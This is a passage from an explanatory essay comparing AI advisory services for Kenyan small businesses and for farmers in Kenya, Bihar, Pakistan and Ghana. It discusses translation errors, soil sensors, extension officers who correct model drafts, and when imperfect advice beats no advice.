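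The trial also did not measure what happens when everybody has the same adviser. The participants lived all over Kenya, so few of them competed with one another. If every stall at the terminus had asked how to attract customers, most would probably have received advice about loyalty schemes and special offers. Otis and colleagues accept that wide use could increase price competition and lower profits, or could spread good practices. Advice that helps one member of a community may therefore not help the community as a whole, and may even harm it.

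### One spoken question about beans

Farm-advice services try to avoid the milk seller's problem by giving the model local information before it answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services, which teams in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar developed between late 2023 and early 2025 with Gates Foundation funding. The five share a basic design. Suppose a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, is waiting for late rain and phones one of the services to ask, in Swahili, when to plant her beans.

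1. A speech recognition program turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation program turns the text into English, because most of the services do their main work in English.
3. Another program identifies the crop as beans and works out that the answer depends on the weather.
4. The service requests a forecast from an outside weather provider. For other questions, it might request soil maps or market prices.
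5. The language model searches a collection of farming documents and finds planting calendars and advice for beans in Kenya. This is retrieval.
6. The model writes an answer that combines the documents with the forecast.
7. The translation program turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech program reads it to her, five to eight seconds after she asked.

The rain forecast, which matters most for her decision, comes from a weather service, and the planting advice comes from agricultural researchers. The model only interprets the question, selects from the documents and explains the result. Developers can correct a bad document or change the weather provider without retraining the model.

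But errors can enter at every step. In Hindi, one pronunciation of "mushroom" sounds like the word for mosquitoes, so a question about growing mushrooms became a question about mosquitoes before it reached the model. Translation programs have also turned some spellings of the Hindi word for unmilled rice into "money". Better information about rice would not have helped the model answer those questions. These mistakes happened in Hindi, which is widely spoken. For Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, speech and translation programs often worked too poorly for the teams to offer a service.

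The documents also caused problems. Most teams collected dozens of sources, and some more than 100, from research institutes, governments and international organisations. Qualified staff had to read them and remove advice that was wrong or out of date. Collis and colleagues found that much of the material was available only in English, omitted important crops or was not specific enough to a region. Even with good documents, a model can retrieve the wrong passage or add claims that no document supports.

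The model's answer to the farmer would also contain nothing about her own field unless she described it. A forecast for the area and a planting calendar do not show that her plot lies in a hollow where water collects or that she has no seed. Collis and colleagues want models to detect when such facts are missing and prompt the user for them.

### What satisfied farmers can show

A research company asked more than 800 farmers who used the five services how likely they were to recommend them, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The five services had an average score of 60, compared with 26 for other digital services for farmers in Kenya and 40 for those in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men, and farmers often shared the advice with others.

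This is good evidence that the services were pleasant and convenient to use, but it does not show that anyone harvested more. The survey did not measure yields or compare the farmers with similar ones who had no access. A farmer who planted on the recommended day and had a good crop cannot know how she would have done had she planted a week later, and good rain can produce a good crop even when the advice was bad. People may also keep returning to an adviser that is doing them no good. In the Kenyan trial, among owners who used the assistant, the weaker ones sent an average of 18.7 messages and the stronger ones 15.5. Collis and colleagues say the next step is to measure effects on yields and livelihoods.

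The main reason farmers in the survey gave for not recommending a service was that its information was incomplete or not relevant to them. Of those who had not applied the advice, half said they could not get or afford the necessary supplies. A farmer who has no money until the harvest cannot follow a recommendation to buy a particular fertiliser, even if it is correct.

A third of the farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and those with less education had more trouble. The sample probably understated this problem, because 30% of the farmers in it had a degree or other higher education, a far larger share than among small farmers in general. Developers who improve a service by studying the questions people already send are measuring demand, and they may miss the farmers in greatest need if those farmers never call.

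### Sensors in the soil

Sensors can supply some facts about a field that a farmer might leave out. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used sensors in the soil at two farms in Pakistan to measure moisture, temperature, acidity, salts and three nutrients. The parts for a basic set cost about $140. The system combined the readings with weather forecasts and passages from local farming manuals, then sent advice over WhatsApp as text or voice messages. It could also send warnings without being asked.

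Five people took part. At each farm, they spent 15 days without the system, 15 days with the readings on an electronic dashboard, and 15 days with the chatbot. They had largely stopped looking at the dashboard by its second week, but used the chatbot almost every day. Some acted on its advice, for example by postponing irrigation or treating acid soil. The chatbot always came last, so familiarity with the project may partly explain why people used it more. The pilot was too short and too small to show any effect on crops. Language models marked the system's answers to 99 test questions. They judged 93% of the answers to the hardest questions correct, but those answers scored only 75% on a separate measure of whether they kept to the retrieved documents.

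Ali and colleagues give an example in which the system reports that moisture in a cotton field has fallen to 30% and that no rain is due for five days, and tells the farmer that she must water by tomorrow evening. This is much better than general advice about cotton because it is specific to her field on that day. But if she takes water from a shared canal, it may be somebody else's turn then. The sensor measures what the plants need, but neither the forecast nor the farming manual contains the community's rule about what happens when someone misses a turn because of mourning. Better instruments would make the advice more convincing, but her neighbours would be no more likely to accept her watering out of turn.

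### Officers who correct the drafts

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Pezego, a service in Ghana in which a person checks a model's advice before it reaches the farmer. The farmer sends photographs of a pest by phone, and the system drafts a recommendation using GPT-5.4 nano, a small 2026 model from OpenAI. An extension officer, a public adviser trained in agriculture, then approves or edits the draft.

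The system looks up which pesticides are legal in a database instead of relying on the model's memory, then checks the draft against rules on approved ingredients, doses and the growth stage of the crop. Li and colleagues ran 1,240 simulated reports through several versions of the system to find out how much this helped. The first score in the table is the share of recommendations that complied with every rule, and the second measures how complete and usable they were.

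| Version | Complied with the rules | Complete and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Model with retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Model with a searchable pesticide database | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Several models that criticise and rewrite drafts | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The model alone broke at least one rule in 38% of cases. Another language model did the scoring. When the researchers compared it with human officers on real drafts, it missed three of the 19 drafts that the officers had substantially changed. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the large improvement from the database is plausible because official records show whether a chemical is approved for a crop.

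Those human judgements came from 135 reports that officers produced and reviewed during training sessions. The officers accepted 116 drafts without substantive change and corrected 19, or 14%. In 16 of the 19, they changed the choice or dose of pesticide. They added the names local shops use for a product, or converted a dose into 30 to 40 millilitres for a farmer's backpack tank. In nine cases they added safety measures, such as keeping the chemical away from water. In nine, some of them the same cases, they added practical steps, such as walking through the field in a Z pattern to look for insects.

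These corrections are mostly knowledge that people can write down once somebody notices it is missing, so the system stores approved advice and reuses it when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the cases are similar enough. In the simulation, it reused stored advice for 60% of reports. Reuse works well for converting a dose, but it is riskier for anything that depended on the first farmer's circumstances, such as which remedy he could afford. The paper is unclear about whether an officer rechecks the advice before the second farmer receives it.

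The 86% acceptance rate also does not measure how much of the advice was right. Officers in a training session may approve a fluent draft they would question in a real field, and nobody checked their decisions against what happened to the crop. A survey covered 30 officers, nearly all of those in the pilot districts. Many said they had noticed the AI make mistakes, and they considered the ability to edit its drafts essential.

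Li and colleagues also surveyed 36 maize farmers, who said they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked it. They valued a button that let them phone that officer. Most thought the app had saved most of their crop. But the survey followed training and demonstrations, had no comparison group, and asked farmers to judge what would have happened without the app. It is therefore better evidence of the farmers' trust than of the app's effect on their crops.

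### When users have to do the checking

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no officer to correct its answers. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. These people rarely struggled to produce a draft, but they found it hard to make the draft accurate, suitable for local readers and safe to send to a client.

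One business owner, who also presented a weekly radio programme, had ChatGPT suggest topics for entrepreneurs, then looked for real examples among Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria. A financial consultant asked three chatbots the same question and compared their answers. A sales manager followed the links a chatbot gave as sources and found that the pages did not exist. Some people looked up statistics elsewhere, and others gave up on a tool when correcting its mistakes about local institutions, language or people took too long.

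The tools have changed a great deal since 2023. Some people in the study used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021, while current chatbots can search the web. But someone still needs to recognise a bad answer. One participant, who trained workers in the power industry, warned against using AI outside one's own field, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". Another had used it to help write a proposal on a subject they barely knew and considered the result a success, though we cannot tell from an interview whether the proposal was as good as it sounded.

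This problem may help explain the results of the Kenyan trial. An owner who already understands prices, costs and customers can discard a poor suggestion, while a struggling owner may need advice more but be less able to judge it. The interviews did not compare weaker and stronger businesses, so they cannot confirm this explanation. But in both studies, a chatbot's value depended on what its user already knew. Comparing several chatbots, as the financial consultant did, is a weak substitute for that knowledge because models often make the same mistakes.

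### Where the local knowledge came from

Each of these services needed something that the model did not have, and each still lacked something that its users needed.

| Service | From instruments and records | From people | Not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan business assistant | Nothing | Whatever the owner typed | What nearby customers would buy |
| Farm services in Kenya and Bihar | Forecasts, soil maps for Kenya, some market prices | Farming documents that staff had checked | Money, seed and fertiliser |
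| Pakistani sensor system | Soil readings, forecasts, market prices | The farmer's location and crop, and local manuals | Whose turn it is to irrigate |
| Ghanaian pest service | A pesticide database and weather data | Officers' corrections | A measure of what happened to the crop |

All four systems deal mainly with business or with growing crops. None of the research tested whether they could advise people about an obligation to a neighbour, a funeral or a dispute over land, so success at farming advice is weak evidence about those subjects. The methods behind that success may not transfer either, because they can rely on data such as readings from a moisture sensor connected to a chatbot, and no instrument measures whether a family has given up its turn.

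An officer who works in the district might know about the family. Such a person contributes much from practical experience, which James Scott called metis. A system that sends every draft to the officer can use that experience without storing it, but only while the officer has time to think about each case. The Ghanaian officers supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, and an officer who approves drafts all day from an office will learn less about the farms than one who visits them.

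### Compared with what people would otherwise do

The value of imperfect advice depends on what farmers would do without it. India has fewer than one extension officer for every 750 farmers, and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. When pests attack, many farmers cannot get an expert's answer in time. The Ghanaian questionnaire listed what farmers might have done before the app existed: pick the insects off by hand, ask a neighbour, buy a spray from a local shop without advice, travel to find an officer, or do nothing because help was too far away or too expensive.

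A pesticide seller knows what is in stock and may have heard which product worked on other farms that month. But the seller earns money only if the farmer buys something, so has little reason to recommend picking insects off by hand. A chatbot's advice need not favour a sale, though a company that sells farm supplies could build one that does. A neighbour has no product to sell and can see the field, but may never have seen the disease.

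A simple calculation shows when advice is better than none. Suppose correct advice gains a farmer *b* bags of maize and wrong advice costs her *c* bags. If the advice is right with probability *p*, following it beats doing nothing on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

In the table's invented example, correct advice gains 10 bags. A mild mistake wastes a spray and loses 4 bags, while a severe one kills much of the crop and loses 30.

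| Source of advice | Chance of being right | Average gain if mistakes are mild | Average gain if mistakes are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension officer | 90% | 8.6 bags | 6 bags |
| Chatbot | 70% | 5.8 bags | −2 bags |
| Pesticide seller | 50% | 3 bags | −10 bags |
| No advice | | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the chatbot is better than the seller and worse than the officer. When mistakes are severe, it is also worse than no advice, which it would beat only if it were right more than 75% of the time. A service could therefore sensibly answer questions about when to weed but refer questions about strong herbicides to a person. It could also raise its users' average gain by recommending that they test advice on one row of plants first, so that a severe mistake becomes a mild one. The fast-food owner limited the risk in a similar way by trying a single new dish.

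The calculation leaves out time, and including it may favour the chatbot. Before they had the app, more than 85% of the Ghanaian officers took hours or days to give a recommendation, and caterpillars keep eating in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that a farmer follows whatever advice she gets. The owners in the Kenyan trial could ignore the assistant, yet the weaker ones still did worse with it than without it. For many of them, relying on their own judgement was apparently better than following the suggestions they chose.

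A service can also weaken farmers' other sources of advice. If a district employs fewer officers because farmers now have a chatbot, it loses its most reliable advisers, who would also have corrected the chatbot's mistakes. If farmers stop asking one another, they may lose warnings that no service provides, such as which stream floods after a dry spring or which household is counting on its turn at the canal. The farmers in Kenya and Bihar often passed on what they had heard from the services, which at least gives neighbours a chance to object before anyone plants.
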